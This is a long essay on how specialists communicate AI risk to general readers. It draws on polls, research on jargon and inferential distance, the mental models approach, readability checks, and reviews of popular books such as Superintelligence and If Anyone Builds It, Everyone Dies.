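More of Pew's respondents expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative (40%) than positive (16%), while 31% expected equal amounts of both. Most (63%) said AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, yet they were also more likely to expect harm from it, so worry doesn't simply come from inexperience.

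*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked, so a writer with readers in several countries can't assume that the American figures apply to all of them.

None of this shows that people share specialists' worries about AI. In Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 37% were worried about job security because of AI. In a national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in May 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, but only 19% expected one on the economy. People can hold all of these opinions without having considered whether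 an AI system might escape human control, so specialists may be wrong to count the 63% as allies.

Answers about regulation are even harder to interpret because they vary so much from poll to poll. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* describes an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought the industry needed guardrails to remain safe. In the Vanderbilt poll, 56% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured regulating AI. The two polls sampled different people, but the wording probably also matters, because "guardrails" and "safe" are more attractive than "regulating".

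### Who knows the specialists' terms

Pew's published questions are about "AI" and "chatbots", not "AGI", "superintelligence" or "alignment", the words a specialist is most likely to leave undefined. Field did ask about specialists' terms in his 2025 survey, but his 111 respondents all had machine-learning experience. Any term they don't know is almost certainly unfamiliar to the general public too.

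In that sample, 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, 23% said the same of *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems that have become more capable than people), and 21% said so of instrumental convergence. Only 8% claimed to know *coherent extrapolated volition*, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had *heard of* instrumental convergence, which makes his respondents look more ignorant than they were.

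Some of this unfamiliarity is ordinary specialisation. Field's survey included terms from machine learning itself, and 41% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a textbook topic. So a researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence hasn't necessarily been avoiding the subject.

People who knew the safety terms were less likely to think AI would be easy to control. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field sees this as support for his view that unfamiliarity produces scepticism. However, about 9% of his respondents were safety researchers, who learn such terms at work and firmly rejected the statement.

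By a rough calculation, the safety researchers alone could account for more than half of the gap between 41% and 15%. If all of them were among the 23% who knew the term, they made up about two-fifths of that group. If none of them agreed with the statement and the remaining three-fifths agreed as often as everyone else, at 41%, agreement in the whole group would be 0.6 × 41%, or about 25%. The 15% is also imprecise, because the group contained only about 25 people.

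Concern about AI also isn't a single scale that people move up as they learn more, because a person can think the danger is real and still think the warnings are exaggerated. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

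Field's reading test, in which opinions hardly changed, used four passages. One was Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, and another came from a Bill Joy essay that focuses on the dangers of other technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. For comparison, some respondents read a *WIRED* article that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. Readers liked Russell's passage best, and at least one objected that the text they had read extrapolated naively from a graph.

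The test would be only weak evidence against the deficit model even with a larger sample, because the reading was meant to take less than five minutes. Someone who has thought about AI for years would hardly change their mind that fast, even if the argument were sound.

### Guessing each other's views

Researchers can test how well experts understand the public by asking each group to predict the other's answers. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) did this in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which asks whether AI systems will ever perceive and feel things from a point of view of their own. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues and 825 US adults. Some respondents gave the probability that such a system would exist by 2034, then guessed the median answer of each group.

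| Whose answer | Actual median | Researchers' median guess | Public's median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Public | 30% | 50% | 40% |

The two groups nearly agreed, but each thought the other was much more inclined to expect machines that can feel. The curse of knowledge would not produce this pattern, because researchers who projected their own views onto the public would have guessed between 25% and 30%, but they guessed 50%. They were about as wrong about their own colleagues, which suggests that many respondents may have written 50% because they had no idea. Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the way they asked the question caused the error.

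The remaining respondents named the year by which they thought such a system would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2050 in both groups, and each group's median guess about its own answer was also 2050. But researchers typically guessed that the public would say 2040, and the public typically guessed that researchers would say 2035. In both versions of the question, each group thought the other was more credulous than it really was.

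These results measure beliefs rather than knowledge. Nobody knows when an AI system will have experiences, if one ever does, so the results can't show whether the public knew the correct answer or whether the researchers overestimated how many people did. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, and most of those who did were probably not specialists in AI risk.

The same survey suggests that non-experts can misunderstand a warning about AI even when they recognise every word. Dreksler and colleagues defined *intelligence* as being able to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, and 59% of the public but only 40% of researchers thought that AI systems probably had it in 2024. Most of the public also thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, but no task on the list drew that answer from a majority of researchers.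 A reader who thinks a machine must have feelings to write a complex book may well think it must have feelings to resist being switched off, and will then take a warning about such resistance as a claim that computers get angry.

### Why people disagree with the warning

The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) can be used to test the deficit model on laypeople. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Its later study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked 1,101 other Americans whether they agreed and why. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers sorted the replies of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons they gave, and one reply could contain several.

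If people disagree because they lack information, their reasons should mostly contain errors that information could correct. The last column below is an interpretation of the reasons, not part of the original coding.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Missing information or different judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Mostly judgement |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Could be either |
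| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Some of each |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Mostly information |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Mostly judgement |
| AI is not sentient or capable enough to do harm | 5.0% | Mostly information |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Could be either |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | Mostly information |

The reasons that most clearly rest on missing information add up to about 14%, or less if some people gave more than one. Several respondents wrote that AI does only what humans program it to do, the same misunderstanding the Searchlight survey found.

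For a writer, the most interesting reason is "not yet". One person pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, and another remembered writing a paper about the dangers of AI in 1984. How capable AI is now is a question of fact, and the answer has changed a lot since these people replied in 2023. But many of them went straight from "AI can't do this today" to "so it shouldn't be a priority today". They were missing a step that specialists assume but rarely state, which is that preparations take a long time and have to begin before the danger arrives.

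Even if better information had changed the mind of everyone who said "not yet", the total would have risen only to about 36%, the same as the share who said that other problems mattered more. Many of the people who gave that reason had climate change in mind, and others thought it absurd to compare AI with nuclear war. Telling them how language models work would not settle which danger deserves money first. The share who put other problems first is probably lower than 36% in the country as a whole, because half the people who disagreed were 30 or younger, and younger respondents gave this reason much more often than older ones (43% against 28%).

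A defender of the deficit model could reply that these judgements also depend on information. Someone who ranks AI below pandemics may never have heard the case for ranking it higher. Rethink Priorities also warns that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations, in which case correcting them would not change the judgements. The survey can't settle either point because it didn't test whether respondents changed their judgements after receiving the missing information.

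Alexander attributes scepticism about AI risk only in small part to ignorance, and mostly to how often people hear that disaster is coming, whether from falling sperm counts, dying bees or collapsing birth rates. They can't investigate every claim, and acting on all of them would completely disrupt their lives, so they wait for firmer evidence and justify waiting with whatever reason comes to mind. He admits to doing the same about sperm counts. He thinks the habit has prevented some terrible overreactions but also slowed the response to COVID. If he is right, such readers need a reason to treat AI as an exception, and another chapter on why alignment is hard won't persuade them.

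### Whether ordinary people already understand

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who used to work at MIRI, thinks his colleagues underestimate the public. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where many specialists write, he says he has been arguing since about 2017 that ordinary people easily understand the case for existential risk. He bases this on informal conversations with Uber drivers, academics and people at social events. He says the argument is simply that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble, and he finds it strange that anyone sees a large inferential gap there. He suspects that people on the forum have planned more drastic measures because they didn't trust outsiders to act reasonably.

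A driver has good reasons to agree with a passenger, so the conversations are weak evidence on their own. But 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement even though it gives no argument, which suggests he is at least partly right.

His one-sentence version leaves out the middle of the five-step argument. A person can accept that a smarter machine could cause trouble and still expect its programmers to tell it not to. Alexander also calls the basic case simple, though his few-sentence summary does mention that nobody really knows how to give AI specific goals. He says he couldn't bring himself to go through the case in depth because doing so felt "boring and pointless". That feeling is a poor guide to whether readers need the explanation, since he also believes most people know nothing about the case.

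Specialists probably do overestimate the public's vocabulary. Even most machine-learning researchers are unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", so a writer who uses it without explaining it has misjudged what nearly every reader knows. Whether specialists also underestimate what the public can understand depends on the idea. The basic worry seems easy to grasp, but people are much less familiar with how companies make AI systems and why that process makes the systems' goals hard to control. An author who spends three chapters establishing that a superintelligence would be dangerous, and one paragraph on how training differs from programming, should probably give more space to training and less to the danger.

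## How explanations lose readers, and how writers can find the gap

Many readers believe that a programmer wrote their chatbot's answers, so an explanation of AI risk has to start from that belief. There can be many unfamiliar steps between it and the conclusion. *Inferential Distance*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes these steps as missing foundations, concepts that one person has to explain before the other can follow the point.

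Even an explanation that isn't difficult can lose readers if it relies on an idea they don't already accept. A physicist who had never heard of evolution would find the evidence for it easy to follow, because physicists already accept that a simpler explanation is usually better. To someone without that background, "it's the simplest explanation" sounds like a matter of taste.

### Why explainers take too few steps

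Yudkowsky popularized the idea of inferential distance among specialists in a series of blog posts in 2007. He argued that people expect these distances to be short because, for most of human history, they were. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, had no writing, and shared nearly all their background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis is or why anyone would want water. Anyone who made a claim with no obvious support was probably a liar or a fool. So when a specialist goes back one step in her explanation and the listener needs five, he assumes she is talking nonsense rather than that he is missing something, and she thinks he is slow.

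Yudkowsky cites no experiments for his claim about our ancestors, and it would be hard to test, but he hardly needs it. If people judge what others know by starting from what they know themselves, they will underestimate inferential distance however their ancestors lived. The practical advice to start from something the audience already accepts, and to base each later statement on an earlier one, doesn't depend on the claim either. *No you need to write clearer*, which is addressed to people who write about alignment, adds that writers should include even the steps that seem obvious, because a skipped step will confuse somebody.

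Yudkowsky had better evidence for a companion essay on the site Read the Sequences, *Illusion of Transparency*, which relies on experiments by Boaz Keysar and his colleagues. In one, Mark eats at a restaurant that June recommended and leaves her a message calling the dinner "marvelous, just marvelous". June has only this message to judge by. Of the people who knew the dinner was bad, 59% thought the message was sarcastic and that June would notice. Of those who knew it was good, only 3% thought she would hear sarcasm.

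In another experiment, some people learned that the forgotten idiom "the goose hangs high" meant the future looks good, while others learned that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group expected an uninformed listener to guess the meaning it had learned.

The essay also reports that, overall, speakers in Keysar and Henly's test with ambiguous sentences thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, when the true figure was 61%. This 11-point error is much smaller than the one in the tapping experiment, but errors compound over a chain of steps. Suppose a reader has to follow all five steps of an argument. If 61% of readers get through each step, 0.61⁵, or about 8%, reach the end. An author who believes the figure is 72% expects 0.72⁵, or about 19%, more than twice as many. These numbers are only an illustration, because real prose gets more across than those sentences did, and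 a reader who follows one step is more likely to follow the next. But a writer who slightly overestimates how many readers follow each paragraph could still greatly overestimate how many follow the whole chapter.

In a third post, Yudkowsky advised explainers to aim several levels lower than feels right, and supported the advice with two anecdotes. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote an explanation of his field for outsiders, and it became one of his most cited papers within the field. Yudkowsky himself wrote an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, a method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. He thought he was writing at an elementary school level, but the people who thanked him were undergraduates, journalists and professors.

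Neither story includes the readers who gave up, or those who found the text too slow. "Aim lower" is also general advice that doesn't specify which parts to simplify. An author who follows it may well add a page on what a computer is and still not explain what "goal" means.

The idea of inferential distance can also become an excuse, because a specialist who fails to convince someone can always say that the distance was too great. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to a podcast interview, cites the economist Robin Hanson on how small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop their own language. Sceptical outsiders don't bother to learn it, so their objections stay general. This would happen whether the group was right or wrong, and a listener who can't see the steps in the argument can't tell which. She is sensible to withhold belief, since otherwise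 any confident stranger could persuade her. Writing out the steps therefore also helps sceptics, who can then say which one they reject.

### How shortening goes wrong

Writers who realise their argument is too long for newcomers usually shorten it. A LessWrong contributor who had discussed AI risk with people outside the forum described three ways this goes wrong, but admitted that the advice came from instinct and conversation rather than tests.

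The first way an explanation can lose readers is by keeping an expert's concepts and just using fewer words for them, so that readers understand each word but not the sentence.

Readers can also take the wrong detail from an example. A poster for the campaign group PauseAI was meant to explain how AGI differs from narrow AI, which does a single kind of task. It showed a narrow AI that learns chess by playing games, and an AGI that invents a chess AI and uses it as a tool. The contributor's partner thought this meant that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs. An AGI might well do that, but the important difference is that it can do many kinds of task.

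The last way to lose readers is to compress a text until nobody would say it aloud. A picture caption in AI Impacts' list of arguments begins "An orangutan uses a stick to control juice" and then describes how humans control the orangutan. It ends with the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. In the contributor's version, chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people can put them in zoos, and the closing question is whether chimps are better off because a more intelligent species exists. Some commenters disagreed about the original question. One preferred it because people really are inventing AI, while another thought the natural answer was that orangutans did not invent humans. None of them had tried either version on a layperson.

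### One argument, line by line

The contributor's example of unadapted concepts was the "powerful black boxes" argument on the same list. According to this argument, people build AI systems without understanding them, which makes bad outcomes more likely. One of its four lines contains at least four ideas: the system starts out random, developers modify it many times, the changes move it towards behaviour they want, and at the end they don't know how it works.

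The contributor's rewrite separates these ideas but makes the mistake the contributor was writing about by using "desired outputs". A commenter pointed out that "output" is a programmer's word and preferred a version by the chatbot Claude, which had "do what we want" instead.

The table takes the argument a few words at a time. The rewrite is an illustration that nobody has tested on readers.

| Wording by AI Impacts | Rewrite | What the writer no longer assumes |
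|---|---|---|
| "developed technology largely through understanding relevant mechanisms" | The engineers who design a bridge know what each part is for. | That the reader can supply an example of a "mechanism" |
| "rather than being manually built" | Nobody writes a chatbot's answers, or the rules that produce them. | That the reader knows AI differs from ordinary software |
| "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors" | Developers start with billions of random numbers. A program then adjusts the numbers again and again, each time in the way that should make the answers slightly better. | That the reader can picture a "random system" and what modifies it |
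| "not understood by human developers" | The developers can see every number, but they mostly cannot tell from the numbers why the chatbot gives a particular answer. | That the reader will not object that people built it |
| "more likely to produce undesired consequences" | They can test it in situations they think of, but it may behave differently in others. | That the reader sees why ignorance matters if the system passes its tests |
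| "If such systems are powerful" | A chatbot's mistake may waste an afternoon. The same kind of mistake could kill people if the system were running a power grid. | That the reader knows what "powerful" means here |

The rewrite is about 40% longer than the 78-word original, and it claims less. It talks about bridges instead of all technology, which makes it harder to dispute, and it ends with deaths from a power failure. AI Impacts lists the objection that the harm need not be large enough to threaten humanity. The plain version makes this gap obvious, but a reader could easily miss it in the original because of the word "catastrophic". To get from a power failure to extinction, the writer has to add the steps about goals and resistance to correction.

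### What jargon does to a reader

Most of the edits in the table replace a term. Writers can also keep the term and define it, as specialists usually do. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues tested both remedies on 650 American adults in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019). Everyone read three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read versions with plain substitutes. In the technical version, for example, a surgical robot works through "motion scaling and tremor reduction", and in the plain one its programming makes its movements more precise and less shaky (Ohio State News, *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, 2020). Some participants could also hover over a technical term to see a definition in the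 same words as the plain version.

Readers given the jargon rated their text 4.57 for ease of reading on a seven-point scale, while those given the plain text rated theirs 5.27. The definitions made no detectable difference to these ratings. People who found the text harder also argued against it more, thought the technologies riskier and supported them less. Bullock and colleagues admit they can't be sure the difficulty caused these reactions, since they measured everything in a single session.

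Hillary Shulman, who led the research, reported further results from the same participants in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*. Those who had read jargon said they were less interested in science and less qualified to discuss it, again whether or not they could see definitions.

That conclusion is too strong for a book author to draw. The paragraph had ten terms in three sentences, and readers had to stop to look each one up. Nobody measured whether they understood the text better afterwards. The experiment shows only that optional definitions don't make very dense jargon feel easier. Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM study suggests* quotes the astrophysicist and novelist Alan Lightman, who thinks there is almost always a nontechnical way to say something technical, but that a writer can use a term as shorthand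 after defining it. A book that needs the idea of alignment on every other page would be tiresome to read if it never used the word.

Definitions probably help more when they fit the reader. *Personalized Real-time Jargon Support for Online Meetings* (2025) describes a program that uses each listener's background to pick out and explain unfamiliar terms during a meeting, and reports that this improved comprehension. In a test of the program with just seven participants, giving everyone the same definitions also improved comprehension, but there were too many definitions, which made participants less engaged. A printed book can't adapt to each reader, which is one reason to use few technical terms.

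Jargon may matter less to people who badly want the information. In *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) gave 393 Americans a text about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy during the first weeks of lockdown. On a seven-point scale, jargon made the policy text feel 0.74 points harder and the flood text 0.47 points harder, but it had no significant effect on the COVID-19 text. They attribute this to urgency, though the news may already have taught people the vocabulary. Specialists who feel that AI is an emergency can't assume that readers feel the same.

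In the same study, jargon made the texts harder, and people found harder texts less credible. But among people who found the text equally easy, those who read jargon rated it 0.35 points more credible. The net effect of jargon was a small gain in credibility, about 0.2 points for floods and 0.1 for policy, which complicates the usual advice to avoid it.

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon can make circular explanations more satisfying, but not complete ones. Across nine experiments with 6,698 participants, they compared explanations that covered every step with circular ones, such as the claim that crushing candy can produce light because the candy is crushed. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" to circular explanations raised their average satisfaction rating from about 2.8 to 3.5. Complete explanations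 scored about 4.4 without jargon, and adding it only made them harder to understand. Invented words had the same effect as real jargon, so participants were evidently not learning anything from the terms. They assumed that the jargon filled the gap in the explanation. A reader told that an AI turned dangerous "because of inner misalignment" might be satisfied in the same way, though the term only restates that the AI had the wrong goals and doesn't explain why.

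Charlie Rapple, writing on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, thinks experts avoid plain words because they are afraid of talking down to people and of looking less expert. Another worry is that easy texts make laypeople overconfident. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, a survey experiment with 1,192 participants, did not find the harmful effects that earlier work had suggested. Readers of texts with less jargon also thought better of the author's integrity and goodwill.

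### Words that look familiar

Readers notice an unfamiliar term like "instrumental convergence" and can look it up. A technical term made of everyday words is harder to notice. One forum writer texted a few friends and relatives a sentence saying that an AI has no concern for people and "only cares about fulfilling its own particular utility function", then asked them what "utility function" meant. In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the decision maker tries to get the outcome with the highest number.

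Six people answered, and none gave that meaning. One wrote "Use". Three thought it was whatever somebody had programmed the machine to do, and one described answering people's questions. The sixth, who had often heard the writer talk about AI, said that this was the core complication of alignment. All six had at least a year of college, and two had computer science degrees.

Six acquaintances can't show how common a belief is. But the three who mentioned programming took the warning to mean nearly the opposite, that the AI does what people told it to, which sounds safe. Because the sentence made sense to them, they had no reason to ask for a definition.

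### The mental models approach

To find misreadings like these, a writer has to ask people what they believe. *Risk Communication* (2002), by Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, describes a systematic way to do this, called the *mental models approach*. Fischhoff is the psychologist who ran the hindsight experiments. Ann Bostrom is not the Bostrom who wrote *Superintelligence*.

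One of their cases was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Radon decays within days, and ventilation can usually solve the problem, but some people they interviewed thought that it contaminates a house permanently. Someone who believes this has a good reason not to test, because a bad result would only mean that her house was ruined. An expert writing a leaflet would be unlikely to mention that radon decays quickly.

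The procedure has five stages, and a writer could apply it to the claim that a capable AI system with the wrong goal might resist being switched off.

1. Researchers draw what experts know as an *influence diagram*, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first affects the second. Here, arrows would lead to "resists being switched off" from the system's goals, its ability to plan and its access to other computers.
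2. They interview laypeople, starting with something as open as "Tell me about switching off an AI system". The interviewer asks for more about whatever the person mentions, and brings up other factors only near the end. A question that mentioned goals too early would teach the person the idea it was supposed to test. After 20 or 30 interviews, few new beliefs usually turn up.
3. A survey of a larger sample shows how common each belief is. The Searchlight survey on how chatbots work resembles this stage, though people could only choose from the answers it offered.
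4. The writer drafts a text around the mistaken or missing beliefs that are common and that affect the conclusion. If many people think a machine needs feelings to resist, the text should deal with that before it gets to planning.
5. New readers try the draft, and the writer revises it.

Laypeople can also correct the experts in these interviews. One might point out that the owner of a profitable system would be reluctant to switch it off, which belongs in the diagram even if a computer scientist forgot it.

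This method is harder to apply to AI than to radon because scientists agree on how radon behaves, while AI researchers disagree about whether better planning would lead a system to resist being switched off. If only specialists drew the diagram, the researchers would treat a well-informed sceptic as a misinformed layperson. A fairer team would include sceptics and mark the arrows they dispute. Writers could then tell readers where experts disagree and why.

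### Cheaper checks

Few authors can pay for interviews and a survey. The cheapest check is a readability score, which many word processors calculate automatically. The common Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The formula measures only the lengths of words and sentences. The invented sentence "Each net has a loss, and we train the net to cut the loss" has 14 words of one syllable each, so its grade is 5.46 + 11.8 − 15.59, or about 1.7, suitable for a child of seven. But it makes sense only to someone who knows that a "net" is a neural network and a "loss" is a measure of its errors. "The computer adjusts billions of numbers until its answers improve" is much clearer to a newcomer, but its grade is about 9.6. An author can use the score to spot a 60-word sentence but not a missing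 step in an explanation, and an author who tries to lower the score may cut the words that explain a step.

Other quick checks have similar limits. A commenter on Rapple's post suggests using software to translate a text into two other languages and back, to see if it still makes sense. This should expose tangled sentences, but software can correctly translate "utility function" even if the reader doesn't understand the term. *Spotting Jargon* (2025), by COMPASS, a group that trains scientists to communicate, describes a "Jargon Wall", an exercise in which participants identify jargon together and look for alternatives. That probably works best when they come from different fields, since colleagues tend to overlook the same words.

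Readers from outside the field can help an author find the missing steps, but asking them whether the text was clear isn't enough, because they can overestimate how much they understood. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* reproduces the summary of an experiment in which people spoke Mandarin to Americans who knew no Chinese. Both the speakers and the Americans overestimated how much the Americans understood. In *Double Illusion of Transparency*, another of his 2007 posts, Yudkowsky recalls an enthusiastic listener who had been telling people that Bayesian reasoning was "the secret of the universe" but turned out not to have understood it.

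A better test is to take the text away and ask the reader to explain it. Cruz and Lombrozo found some evidence for this. When participants had to write their own explanations, their satisfaction with the circular, jargon-filled ones fell by 0.42 points, while their ratings of the plain ones rose slightly. Asking them a follow-up question that they could answer only from a complete explanation had a similar effect. For a chapter on training, an author might ask readers what a company would have to do to stop its chatbot from giving a certain harmful answer. A reader who says "delete it from the database" has misunderstood the chapter, even if she found it clear.

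The contributor who described the three failures uses an easier version, imagining how a reader would summarise the text. But an imagined reader knows whatever the author assumes readers know, so this can't reveal that the assumption is wrong. Using chatbots as test readers has a similar problem, because their training already covers the vocabulary.

It also matters who the test readers are. A drama teacher who read the contributor's improved examples guessed that about ten of the roughly 100 people he regularly deals with would understand them if they spent 20 seconds on them. Specialists' friends are probably more like those ten than the other 90. Test readers also quickly stop being newcomers. The sixth person in the "utility function" test had heard so much about AI that he or she answered like an insider. So an author who expects to write three drafts should save some readers for the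 third.

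## The popular books: intended readers, methods and reach

Newcomers can show an author where a draft loses them, but which newcomers to ask depends on whom the book is for. Since 2013, writers on AI risk have written for very different readers, and at least one wrote for somebody much like himself.

### From *Our Final Invention* to *Obsolete*

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, wrote one of the first books on the subject for general readers, *Our Final Invention* (2013). He interviewed researchers and reported their worries as a journalist, when few people outside the field had heard them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, followed with *Superintelligence* in 2014. It became a bestseller, although Bostrom says in the preface that he wrote with an earlier version of himself in mind as the reader, and that this might turn out to be a small audience. Such readers are also hard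 to write for, because people remember their own earlier ignorance badly.

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, is easier for newcomers. It begins with a story and then asks readers which of several futures they would prefer. Stuart Russell moved most of the technical material in *Human Compatible* (2019) to appendices and spent much of the main text on a remedy. In *The Alignment Problem* (2020), the science writer Brian Christian connected faults in existing software, such as racial bias, with fears about future systems. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, treated AI as one danger among several in *The Precipice* (2020) and estimated a chance of about one in ten that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century.

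The authors discussed above all wrote before ChatGPT. Two books that came after it are *Uncontrollable* (November 2023), by the policy analyst Darren McKee, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. The journalist Garrison Lovely aimed *Obsolete* (2026) at a narrower group of newcomers. In his newsletter, also called *Obsolete*, he says he wanted to bring anyone up to date, "especially skeptics and lefties", and to write something insiders would learn from.

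Sceptics also write for the general public. Unlike specialists, who tend to assume that readers have heard too little about advanced AI, they assume that readers have heard plenty, much of it from people with something to sell. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor teach readers to tell AI that works from AI that doesn't, and give one chapter to the question of extinction. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom and of paradise both exaggerate what the technology can do.

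The assumed readers in the table are partly an inference from how each author writes. Page counts are approximate and vary between editions.

| Book | Assumed reader | Opening move | Length | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | Reader of popular journalism | An AI improves itself on an isolated computer | 320 pages | The danger is serious and too few people are working on it |
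| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | The author's younger self | Sparrows plan to raise an owl as a servant | 330 pages | Solve the control problem before building superintelligence |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | Curious reader with no settled view | A secret team uses an AI to take over the world | 360 pages | Decide now what future we want |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | General reader, with appendices for others | What would be the biggest event in humanity's future? | 340 pages | Build machines that are uncertain about what people want |
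| Christian, *The Alignment Problem* | Reader of long science journalism | A boy in the 1930s teaches himself logic in a library | 480 pages | Present faults and future dangers belong to one problem |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | General reader interested in ethics | Human history may be only beginning | 470 pages | AI is the largest of several existential risks |
| McKee, *Uncontrollable* | Newcomer with no science background | Everyday experiences | Over 10 hours of audio | Much is uncertain, so act now to make AI safe |
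| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Broad audience | The 2023 extinction statement was an understatement | 230 pages, over 6 hours of audio | Stop the race to superintelligence |
| Lovely, *Obsolete* | Newcomers, especially sceptics and people on the left | Companies aim to replace human labour | 18 chapters | Organise to stop them |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | People confused by claims about AI | Imagine having one word for every kind of vehicle | 350 pages | Worry more about products that don't work and people who misuse AI |
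| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | People tired of AI promotion | What AI hype is | 280 pages | Resist the hype, including the hype about doom |

Narayanan and Kapoor open by addressing a gap in readers' knowledge. They imagine people who have only the word "vehicle" and argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that some of them mean bicycles and others mean trucks. Similarly, someone who uses "AI" for both a spam filter and a superintelligence needs to distinguish the two before she can judge a warning about either.

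### Two books for the same newcomer

McKee described his intended reader more precisely than most. McKee (2023) wrote in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk* that no up-to-date book was devoted to AI safety for people who had never encountered the issue, including those with no science background. He warned people who already followed the subject that they would find little new in his book, and recommended it for their friends and relatives and for some policymakers. He introduces the main ideas through everyday activities such as ordering a pizza or cleaning a room.

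Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted readers from outside the field. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares describes a concise book of about 60,000 words. That was a big change in length for Yudkowsky, whose Harry Potter fan fiction, written to teach people to reason better, is longer than *War and Peace*. Somebody who helped with the book recalls a year of cutting and redrafting. The aim was for readers to understand the argument and to feel that their neighbours and political leaders could understand it too, much as the 2023 statement was meant to create common knowledge.

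The authors kept the text short by moving many objections to a website, which readers reach by scanning a QR code at the end of each chapter. One early reader liked that the book told a single story and didn't keep stopping to answer critics. However, a reviewer for Transformer, a publication that covers AI, complained in *Book Review* that the authors never properly explain why humans keep monkeys around if a superintelligence would not keep humans. A commenter replied that the website answers the same question about horses. If a professional reviewer thought the answer was missing, casual readers probably will too.

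McKee thinks most people will never scan the codes, and that audiobook listeners are even less likely to. He has a conflict of interest, since he wrote a competing book that he says is the better introduction for a layperson. He has also offered free copies to anyone willing to compare the two. His review of Yudkowsky and Soares is still useful because he had spent a long time thinking about the same reader.

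His main complaint is that the book is too short. He thought several chapters stopped just as they were getting started. For example, the authors write that it might help if more people knew how frightened experts are and how fast the field is moving, but they describe both only briefly. He would have made the book at least 20% longer, or about 72,000 words. He estimates that his own book is 40–60% longer than theirs, or roughly 84,000 to 96,000 words.

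McKee also found the style too scientific. The authors compare AI training with evolution, but he points out that most people don't really know how evolution works, so the comparison needs more explanation. He thought the passage on sexual selection, the process that gave peacocks their tails, was too brief for readers new to the idea. He made similar complaints about the details of language models and nuclear reactors.

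McKee admits that his view of what newcomers need may be only a preference. A commenter replied that his review mostly showed that McKee's guess about the public differed from Soares's. Neither author has published a test in which laypeople read both books and then explain the argument.

His advice to add pages also conflicts with his observation that many of the people he wants to reach read only a couple of non-fiction books a year. Such readers may be more willing to start a book of 230 pages than one of 350, and more likely to finish it. Only a trial could show whether the extra explanation would make up for the readers put off by the added length.

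### Whether readers found it clear

Other readers found the same text easy. A review in the Indian newspaper Business Standard praises the first part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on how companies produce modern AI, for bringing "great clarity". The security expert Bruce Schneier called the book rigorous but very readable. The actor Stephen Fry said he had waded through scores of books on the subject and knew none that explained it better to the general reader. Publishers choose endorsements like Schneier's and Fry's because they are favourable, so the newspaper review is better evidence.

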